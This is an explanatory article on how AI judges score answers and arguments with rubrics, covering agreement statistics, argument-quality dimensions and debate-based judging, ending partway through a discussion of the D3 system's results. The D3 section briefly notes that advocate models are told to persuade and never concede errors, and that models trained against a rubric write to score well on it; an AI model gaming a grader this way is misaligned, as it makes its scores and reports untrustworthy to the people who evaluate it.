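# Rubric-based scoring of arguments by AI judges

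## What does an AI judge do with a rubric?

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another model. Researchers use AI judges for work that a program can't check mechanically, such as essays, medical advice and policy arguments, because expert readers are slow and expensive. The judge normally works from a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale or a yes-or-no test for each. Researchers use the scores to rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and, increasingly, to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

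Both uses treat the score as a measurement of how good the answer is. Whether this is justified depends partly on how the judge produces the score.

### One answer, from prompt to total

One reply to the question "Why is winter colder than summer?" is "Winter is colder because the Earth is farther from the Sun at that time of year, so less heat reaches the ground." This reply is short, clear and to the point, but it is wrong. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

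To grade a reply, a program sends the judge a prompt, a block of text containing the question, the reply, the criteria (say relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity), the scale (say 1 to 5) and instructions on the output format. The judge writes a few sentences of reasons and then a number for each criterion, perhaps 5 for relevance, 1 for accuracy, 2 for depth and 5 for clarity. The program then combines the four numbers. A plain average gives 3.25, above the scale's midpoint of 3. If the rubric's author gives accuracy three times the weight of each other criterion, the average falls to (5 + 3×1 + 2 + 5) / 6 = 2.5, below the midpoint.

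These scores are invented, but they are combined in the usual way. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging scores as the default in rubric-based training, with a weighted sum used when the task specifies how important each criterion is.

Many prompts ask the judge to give its reasons before its score. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so the reasons can affect the score only if they come first. Even then, the reasons may not accurately describe how the judge reached the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source rubric-grading toolkit that requires an explanation for every verdict, but warns that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace human review.

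The program can ask for all the scores at once or send each criterion to the judge separately. Rao and Callison-Burch send each one separately, so two judges and ten criteria require twenty requests. They want to avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. For example, a judge that has just given the winter reply a high score for clarity might score its astronomy more leniently. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives the judge only the response and a single criterion, without the original question, and asks for a yes or no. The rationale is that each criterion should make sense by itself and that the question might confuse the judge.

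### From overall ratings to checklists

Long before language models, teachers used rubrics to give an essay either one overall mark, which educators call holistic grading, or separate marks for things like content and organisation, which they call analytic grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, applies this distinction to AI judges and adds a finer-grained type, the "atomic" rubric, which consists of single yes-or-no statements.

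The best-known early judge prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is close to the holistic end. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade the answers. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a single rating from 1 to 10. It doesn't define or weight the six factors, so how much creativity makes up for how much inaccuracy is left to GPT-4. The paper lists combining these dimensions into a single metric as one of its limitations.

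"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also tests pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can catch differences too small to show up in separate scores. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers (10 answers make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When the order of two very similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Scoring each answer separately avoids both problems, but the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

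Zheng and colleagues also tested giving the judge a reference answer, which is a correct or model answer to compare with. They took ten mathematics questions and presented the answers in both orders, making 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and putting a reference answer in the prompt cut them to 3. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself in a separate request, so it could often solve the problems and went wrong only when shown somebody else's wrong answer.

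Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, moved towards analytic grading. Their prompt names one criterion, such as coherence, defines it in a sentence or two, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, which then becomes part of the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran into a problem that anyone using such scales should expect: on some tasks the model gave nearly everything the same score, often a 3, and it kept to whole numbers even when asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Their remedy was to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigned to it:

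$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

A judge that puts 10% on a 2, 60% on a 3 and 30% on a 4 returns the weighted average, 3.2, instead of 3. On a set of news summaries, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without the steps the judge wrote for itself, the correlation was 0.500, so those steps added little. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) still uses this form to grade chatbot replies for informativeness, coherence and "humanness".

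The difference between a 3 and a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale is vague unless the rubric has level descriptions, which state what each score means. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to score responses using such descriptions. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 graded responses that GPT-4 had also produced. Each training example contained an instruction, a response, a criterion with a description for every score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth a 5. The model learned to write feedback and then the score. Across 45 rubrics, its scores correlated with those of human graders at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4.

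It is less clear how much the level descriptions contribute to that success. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues compared prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets with human ratings. The simplest prompt was an instruction to rate a text's quality from 1 to 5. The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The fullest also described every level, from "The story is full of absurd things" for a 1 to full agreement with common sense for a 5. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, and then to 0.469 with the full descriptions. The descriptions helped more on some material, including one set of stories, where the average correlation across all judges rose from 0.273 to 0.340. Prometheus 2, a successor trained for this kind of rubric, reached only 0.266 over the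 eight datasets, though it had no reference answer to work from in these tests.

The criteria so far, such as coherence and relevance, can apply to any question. Since 2025, many new benchmarks have used task-specific rubrics, in which each criterion states something that a good answer to one question must contain, and the judge only decides whether it is there. The idea is somewhat older, as *Xpertbench* (2026) credits the earlier benchmark WildBench with task-specific checklists, but the scale is new. Chen and colleagues report that HealthBench, a 2025 set of 5,000 medical conversations, involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria. *Xpertbench* has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task.

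A rubric of this type for the winter question might look like this. Reply A is the one quoted earlier. Reply B explains that the northern half of the Earth leans away from the Sun in December, and adds that the Earth is farther from the Sun then.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains that the winter Sun is lower or shines for fewer hours | 3 | no | no |
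| Mentions that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons | 2 | no | no |
| Blames the distance from the Sun | −4 | yes | yes |

Rao and Callison-Burch give a general formula for the total. When a rubric contains at least one positive weight, and the judge decides every item, it comes to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 1 becomes 1. Reply B gets (5 − 4) / 10 = 0.1. Reply A comes out at −0.4, hence 0. *LifeSearch* (2026), which grades the reports of AI research agents, uses the same fraction with a pass or fail on each item, and then averages over tasks so that a task with a long rubric counts no more than one with a short rubric.

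Reply A scored 3.25 out of 5 under the generic rubric and 0 under this one. The example was built to produce that result, so it isn't evidence about real judges, and experiments are needed to find out whether task-specific criteria bring scores closer to expert verdicts. The example does show that the choice of rubric changes who needs to know the astronomy. A judge scoring "accuracy, 1 to 5" must know what causes the seasons, but with the checklist only the rubric's author must know this, and the judge just has to recognise a statement when it appears.

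So the rubric's author matters a lot, and the author is not always a person. *BLUEX v2* (2026) takes questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and uses a language model, Sabiá-4, to break the official expected answers into yes-or-no items of equal value. Sabiá-4 also judges the responses, with a short justification for each item, and is one of the 21 models being tested. *BLUEX v2* acknowledges the circularity, but responds that the items come from official answers and that a check against human graders found no favouritism towards any model family.

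Yes-or-no items don't allow partial credit, which may be a gain or a loss. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared a two-way verdict with a three-way one that allowed "partly". It measured how well AI judges matched human graders by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every label equally. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the gap comes from the number of labels itself. If all labels are equally common, random guessing scores 0.5 with two labels and 0.33 with three, a difference of 0.17.

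Splitting a judgment into many small ones can also hide what is missing from the whole. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which judges that used a detailed rubric to give one overall verdict did better than item-by-item judges on tasks where completeness mattered. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training, either computes a weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts or gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score.

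### Measuring agreement

Researchers check an AI judge's scores by comparing them with scores from people, ideally experts in the subject. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which both graders give the same score. This figure is easy to inflate, for example by leaving out ties. When Zheng and colleagues left out all ties on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human graders in 85% of comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

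Some agreement comes about by luck. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they split on the remaining 20, with each grader passing 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80%. But each of them passes 80 answers out of 100, so two graders who handed out passes at that rate without reading anything would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

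$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6 if passes and fails were equally common, because chance agreement would then be 50%. Kappas from datasets with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

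An AI judge's agreement with human graders also means little without a human baseline, which is how well the graders agree with one another on the same answers. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several AI judges marked whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion. The best judge had an average kappa of 0.605 with the experts, which would look mediocre on its own but is slightly higher than the 0.589 the two experts reached with each other.

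Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. For ordered scales researchers often prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which charges each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got score $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement of four levels counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

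Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers, ignoring the scores themselves. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of answers that both graders order the same way with the number they order oppositely. Pearson correlation, which Kim and colleagues and Murugadoss and colleagues report, uses the scores and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line. None of these measures detects severity, a grader's tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do. Suppose an expert gives five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the judge scores each one three points higher, at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Every correlation is exactly 1, but exact agreement is 0 and quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.31. The judge picks the same best answer as the expert, but with a pass mark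 of 5 it passes all five answers, while the expert passes only two.

Real results can also look very different depending on the measure. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, each with ordered levels. Only 38% to 58% of the scores matched the reference labels exactly, but 85% to 93% were within one level of them, and the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.79.

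Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two graders, even if some of them skipped an answer. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Users can count all disagreements equally for unordered labels, or weight them by squared distance for numbers. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Liu and colleagues quote an alpha of 0.07 for people who compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. When human graders disagree that much, we can learn very little about an AI judge from its poor agreement with any one of them.

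## What do the criteria mean for an argument?

An argument gives reasons, or premises, for a conclusion. A grader can ask whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the argument would convince anybody. The criteria of relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity don't exactly match these questions. Argumentation theorists have developed more specific criteria, and researchers have turned them into rubrics and tested them with both people and AI judges.

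### The parts of argument quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combines them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. Three of these are cogency, the logical quality of an argument; effectiveness, its power to persuade; and reasonableness, its contribution to settling the issue. The rest are 11 sub-dimensions of these three, and overall quality.

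| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Is it rational to believe the premises? |
| | Local relevance | Do the premises count for or against the conclusion? |
| | Local sufficiency | Do they give enough reason to draw the conclusion? |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Does the author come across as worth believing? |
| | Emotional appeal | Do the emotions it creates make the audience more open to the argument? |
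| | Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous, simple and on topic? |
| | Appropriateness | Does the style suit the issue? |
| | Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | Would the audience accept the use of this argument, and the way the author puts it? |
| | Global relevance | Does it help people to reach a conclusion on the issue? |
| | Global sufficiency | Does it answer the objections one would expect? |

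The local dimensions are about the link between an argument's premises and its conclusion, and the global ones are about the wider debate. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the difference with an argument against the death penalty, on the grounds that everyone has a right to life, even murderers, and executing people violates it. The logic seems fine and the wording is clear, but some readers will reject the first premise, and others will think that a different argument matters more to the debate.

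A judge that has to score "relevance" could be scoring a premise's relevance to the issue or its relevance to the conclusion. Suppose that someone in a debate about banning plastic water bottles writes, "Bottled water is expensive, so the bottles pollute the land." The price of bottled water has some bearing on the ban, but none on whether the bottles pollute the land.

The closest match for accuracy is local acceptability, which is whether a premise is rational to believe. Theorists replaced truth with acceptability because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. For example, a fact-checker cannot look up whether everyone has an inalienable right to life, but a grader can still judge whether that claim is rational to believe.

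Depth has no single counterpart. It could mean that the premises give enough support (local sufficiency) or that the author deals with objections (global sufficiency), and a judge may also take it to mean plenty of detail. Clarity has a counterpart as one part of effectiveness. A rubric with our four criteria and equal weights therefore gives a quarter of its marks to one component of persuasion and leaves out credibility, emotional appeal and arrangement. There is some justification for giving clarity this weight, since vague wording can hide a fallacy, and Wachsmuth and colleagues also describe clarity as a prerequisite of good logic.

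The most surprising omission is validity, which none of the four criteria or 15 dimensions covers. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Wachsmuth and colleagues found validity in the theories they surveyed, along with "well-formedness", which covers consistency, not begging the question and using a valid rule of inference. They left out well-formedness because they considered it only a refinement of acceptability. They preferred cogency to strict soundness (validity plus true premises) because most everyday arguments make their conclusions reasonable without guaranteeing them.

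That is a fair description of everyday arguments, but it makes a low score for local sufficiency ambiguous. The evidence may be thin, or the author may have made a logical mistake that no amount of similar evidence would fix.

### Three arguments about whales

Three invented answers to the question "Are whales fish?" show what this means in practice.

- Argument A has a true conclusion and a bad reason: "Whales are not fish. They live in the sea, and plenty of animals that live in the sea are not fish."
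- Argument B is valid but has a false premise: "Every animal that spends its whole life in water is a fish. Whales spend their whole lives in water. Therefore whales are fish."
- Argument C is sound but badly written: "the thing with whales is milk, there babys drink it from the mother and no fish does that none of them so how can they be fish there not"

The table gives scores that a careful grader could defend. The first four rows use a 1–5 scale, and cogency uses the 1–3 scale that Wachsmuth and colleagues chose.

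| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Cogency | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every statement in argument A is true, so a grader who checks facts one at a time has to give it 5 for accuracy. But the same reasoning would prove that cod are not fish, because cod live in the sea too. A grader who takes "accuracy" to include the reasoning will give it about 2. Relevance is ambiguous in the same way, because the argument is on topic but its premises hardly support its conclusion. Cogency is easier to score, because the premises are plainly insufficient.

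Argument B's reasoning is valid, but its first premise, that everything living in the sea is a fish, is false, since octopuses live there and aren't fish. One grader might count the false conclusion as a second error and give accuracy a 1, while another might treat it as a consequence of the first error and give a 2. Neither can give credit for the valid reasoning, because no row of the rubric covers it. Graders could also dispute the cogency score if the audience were different. The theorists tie acceptability to what the audience can rationally believe, and a small child may have good reason to believe the first premise.

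Argument C is the only one of the three that ought to convince anybody. Graders will agree that it is unclear, but may disagree about whether the bad writing should lower its other scores. A grader who can't work out what the author means can't check whether it is accurate. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has a sensible rule for such cases. When a human expert gives an argument a very low clarity score, the paper compares the AI judge with the expert only on clarity and overall quality, because the expert's other scores are probably unreliable.

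Under the more generous reading of relevance and accuracy, argument A averages 4.0 over the four criteria, while argument C can average at most 3.75. So a grader can follow the generic rubric faithfully and still rank an argument that proves nothing above a sound one.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models, like people, tended to judge an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logic. An AI judge with this tendency would overrate the reasoning in A, whose conclusion is true, and underrate it in B.

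### How far experts agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 short texts from online debate sites on all 15 dimensions. All three experts accepted 304 of the texts as arguments. Agreement on those 304, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. It was 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness, 0.50 for reasonableness and 0.35 for clarity.

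These modest figures overstate the experts' agreement, because for each dimension they describe only the two experts who agreed most. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, calculated alpha for all three experts and found values from 0.17 (appropriateness and global sufficiency) to 0.45 (reasonableness), with clarity at 0.25. In an earlier trial, seven of the 2017 paper's authors scored 20 comments using simpler guidelines, and agreement did not exceed 0.22 on any dimension.

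Wachsmuth and colleagues point out that at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. These figures are high partly because there were only three scores to choose from. If three graders picked scores at random, at least two would match 78% of the time, because all three would differ only 2/3 × 1/3 = 22% of the time. All three experts agreed on 17% to 45% of the arguments, compared with 11% for random picking.

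*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) introduced a larger collection of 5,285 texts from debate forums, question-and-answer forums and restaurant reviews. The expert annotators, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, had difficulty telling the 15 dimensions apart. Lauscher and colleagues therefore asked for scores only on cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, and turned the sub-dimensions into guiding questions. Alpha between the experts and a group of crowd workers was 0.42 to 0.53 on the question-and-answer posts but only 0.11 to 0.21 on the debate posts, which are more obviously argumentative.

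One of their debate posts, probably ironic, defends censorship by saying that if everybody just repeated what "Our Leader" says, there would be no need for firing squads. The three experts gave it 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness. Someone who takes the post as sincere and someone who takes it as satire are in effect grading different arguments, so a more precise definition of effectiveness wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

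The experts' scores also raise doubts about how separate the dimensions are. In the 2017 corpus, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, and each of the three main dimensions correlated with overall quality at 0.81 to 0.86. Perhaps arguments that are good in one way are usually good in others, or perhaps there was a halo effect, in which the experts' impression of one quality influenced their scores for the others.

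Length also predicts the experts' scores. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' average scores on topics the models hadn't seen. A model that used only length features, such as counts of characters, words and sentences, missed the overall quality score by 0.36 points on average. Adding all the other features, including style, spelling and evidence, gave an error of 0.37, and always guessing the mean score gave 0.45. An AI judge could therefore agree fairly well with the experts on this corpus by rewarding length, although longer arguments may well be better, since it takes some words to give reasons.

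### AI judges on the same dimensions

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the 2017 corpus to two models that are now very old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. In each prompt, they included one argument and the definition of one dimension, and asked for a score from 1 to 3 or "cannot judge". They repeated every prompt at least three times to check whether each model's answers were consistent.

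GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were each more consistent across repeated runs than the three experts were with one another. Alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 to 0.99 for PaLM 2, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.40 for the experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues take this as a sign of potential reliability, but a judge that always prefers the longer argument would be just as consistent.

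The comparison between the models and people used only the arguments on which all the human graders in a group had given the same score. For the experts, this left between 53 and 136 arguments per dimension. Agreement reached 0.71 for PaLM 2 on appropriateness and global relevance, but GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts on both kinds of sufficiency. That disagreement matters because logical mistakes should show up in the sufficiency scores. The high agreement figures are also probably inflated, because the selection removed every argument on which the experts' scores differed.

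The same paper recommends language models as additional graders because adding PaLM 2's scores to the experts' raised alpha. One set of PaLM 2 scores lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, but three sets raised it to 0.44 and five to 0.50. PaLM 2's runs were often nearly identical, so much of the rise may come from agreement among those runs.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) tested comparing arguments instead of scoring them. It used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, in 13,952 pairs. Crowd workers had already compared the arguments in each pair for cogency (logical quality), effectiveness (rhetorical quality) and reasonableness (dialectical quality). Twelve open-weight models, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, answered "A", "B" or "Tie" for each pair on each dimension. Each model did this three times, and the majority answer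 counted.

To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every argument a strength $\gamma$ and assumes that the probability of argument $i$ beating argument $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the results, so an argument gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Ocampo and colleagues counted a tie as one win for each side.

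The best judge was Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt. It gave the same answer as the crowd workers in 52.9% of comparisons, and its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the ranking from the human answers. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and calls it moderate. I would not call it that, because the paper's calculation gives a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 to a judge that always answers "A". The usual formula gives such a judge exactly 0, since its observed agreement is the same as its chance agreement.

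Always answering "A" agrees with the crowd workers 46% to 48% of the time, so Llama-70B was only about six percentage points better. Llama-70B's ranking is more impressive, because always answering "A" gives a Spearman correlation of just 0.12. There is no human baseline, because only one crowd worker judged each pair.

Llama-70B's correlations were almost the same for logic (0.479), rhetoric (0.488) and dialectic (0.464). Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder than the others. The judge may also have been making much the same overall comparison each time. The simplest prompt changed only one adverb between dimensions, such as "logically" or "rhetorically". Describing the sub-dimensions in the prompt raised Llama-70B's agreement only from 52.3% to 52.4%.

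Newer models do better on the 2017 corpus, at least when they only have to pick the better of two arguments. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) tested judges on 94 pairs from the corpus. GPT-5.5, with no rubric, chose the preferred argument in 90% of them. Three smaller models scored each argument separately on the 14 dimensions other than overall quality, and Dhole and colleagues added up each argument's scores. The preferred argument got the higher total in 65% to 76% of pairs when the models answered yes or no for each dimension, and in 71% to 90% when they gave scores from 1 to 10.

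Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose the most, from 65% to 90%, partly because yes-or-no verdicts gave it 17 tied totals, which count as failures. Without the ties, its accuracy was about 79% with yes-or-no verdicts and 91% with the longer scale. Dhole and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 as a judge with a rubric, so its result doesn't show that judges do better without one.

Dhole and colleagues' main experiment casts doubt on what such accuracy means. They had language models translate the 14 criteria into ordinary computer programs, which then scored the arguments without an AI judge. One program by GPT-5.5, which relies on lists of words such as "because", "therefore", "however" and "study", picked the preferred argument in 81% of pairs. The best program, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 91%. None of these programs can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so a judge could score about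 90% on this test without being able to do so. They add that the models may have memorised parts of the corpus.

Results on other material are mixed. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had AI judges grade debate speeches, and found that some, including Qwen-72B, agreed with the human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) had models and a teacher grade 35 student counterarguments on criteria such as focus, logic and correctness. Agreement with the teacher, measured by Gwet's AC2 (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.33 for every model except LLaMA, which got 0.17. Students agreed with the teacher better than any model did. With 35 texts and one teacher, the second study is weak evidence about AI judges in general.

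Cooper and colleagues chose criteria closer to what a philosopher would look for. Their dataset has 951 critiques of positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory and politics, with expert scores from 0 to 1. Each critique has scores for centrality, which is how much the point under attack matters to the position, and strength, which is how well the attack succeeds. It also has scores for correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (material that does nothing to criticise the position) and overall quality.

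Even with these definitions, experts divided credit differently between centrality and strength. For one critique of approval voting, an expert gave 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave 0.50 and 0.55. Their overall scores were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.27, as were the products of centrality and strength, at 0.32 and 0.28. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare judges with experts on the product rather than on either score alone.

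More capable models generally matched the experts better, but letting a model reason at length before scoring didn't usually help. One of the largest errors by Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, concerned an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought".

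The objection fails, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a moral belief without endorsing it. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, and between 0 and 0.2 for correctness. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and 1.0. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different critique, which objects to the second premise. That premise, that if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true then Bertie ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do, is already a moral claim.

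## How does a judge score a debate over two answers?

Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, although a one-sentence reply would have exposed it. A second model with a reason to look for that reply might have supplied it. Grading by debate therefore has two models defend different answers and attack each other's, so a judge that misses an error in one model's argument can still learn of it from the other model.

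In a debate, the judge applies the rubric to the defence of each answer as well as the answer itself, and a defence can be good even when the answer is bad.

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) describe a debate system whose rubric extends the criteria of relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. They posted the paper in October 2024, and Harrasse and colleagues published a heavily revised version in March 2026.

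### Advocates, a judge and a jury

D3 takes a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. In the main experiments one model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, plays every role. Advocates argue for the answers, a judge scores their defences, and a jury votes. The judge gives each defence a score from 1 to 20 on six criteria:

- relevance: whether the defence deals with the question
- accuracy: whether its information is correct and its sources are credible
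- depth: how thorough and complete the analysis is
- clarity: how clearly it is written and how logically it flows
- strength of reasoning: how well logic and facts support it
- reply to the opponent: how well it answers the other side's points

The judge then adds up the six scores, so the total ranges from 6 to 120. Every criterion has the same weight, and the prompt doesn't describe what each score level means. Some criteria overlap: a gap in the logic could lower the score for clarity (which includes "logical flow"), depth, or strength of reasoning, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. The accuracy criterion rewards credible sources, but the prompts don't mention a search tool, so the judge has to trust an advocate's sources without checking them.

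The last criterion, addressing the opponent, applies only in a debate, and it can reward the wrong side. Suppose one advocate argues that winter is cold because the Earth's axis is tilted, and the other argues that it's cold because the Earth is farther from the Sun. The advocate for distance can correctly say that the distance varies and that the opponent hasn't explained how a tilt makes anything colder. If the advocate for tilt never mentions that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, the advocate for distance earns marks on this criterion despite defending the wrong answer.

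Five jurors decide the verdict by majority vote. Each has a persona: a retired ethics professor, a young environmental activist, a middle-aged business owner, a social worker, and a technology entrepreneur. They read the whole transcript, score both answers and give reasons. The judge's total is used only to break a tie, which requires at least one juror to score the answers equally. However, the transcript includes the judge's scores, so the rubric may influence the jurors, though Harrasse and colleagues don't measure how much.

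D3 has two protocols. In MORE (Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation), three advocates for each answer write defences in parallel. Another prompt merges the three into one defence, which is supposed to be stronger than any of them. The judge scores the two merged defences only once, so the advocates can't use its feedback to revise their arguments.

In SAMRE (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation), each answer has one advocate, and the debate can last up to five rounds. The judge scores both defences after each round and writes about 50 words of feedback for each side. The advocates then revise their arguments, using the feedback and the opponent's last argument. The debate stops when the difference in scores stabilizes or the budget runs out. 58% of debates ended by the second round, and debates lasted 2.71 rounds on average.

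The defences are not neutral evidence. The prompts call the advocate "fierce", list the criteria of relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, and "logic and factuality", and tell it to use "rhetoric and persuasion to win over the audience". They never tell it to admit a mistake. Each advocate therefore writes to score well on a rubric it has largely seen, a problem that gets worse when developers train models against the rubric. One of the judge's prompts also asks for feedback that will lead to "more divergent scores" in later rounds, so a growing gap between the two sides' scores may partly reflect the instructions.

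### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Harrasse and colleagues tested D3 on three benchmarks with human preferences: MT-Bench; AlignBench, which has 683 questions on helpfulness, harmlessness and ethical reasoning; and AUTO-J, which has 3,436 pairs of answers from 58 kinds of task. The table gives the results from the revised version. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the system chose the answer that people preferred. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, indicate the cost.

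| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| PandaLM, a model trained to grade | 75.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 1,100 |
| PRD, peer ranking and discussion | 76.8% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 3,100 |
| ChatEval, a debate among personas | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

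MORE beat the single judge by 12.6 percentage points on MT-Bench. SAMRE added another 1.2 points, but used about 50% more tokens than MORE.

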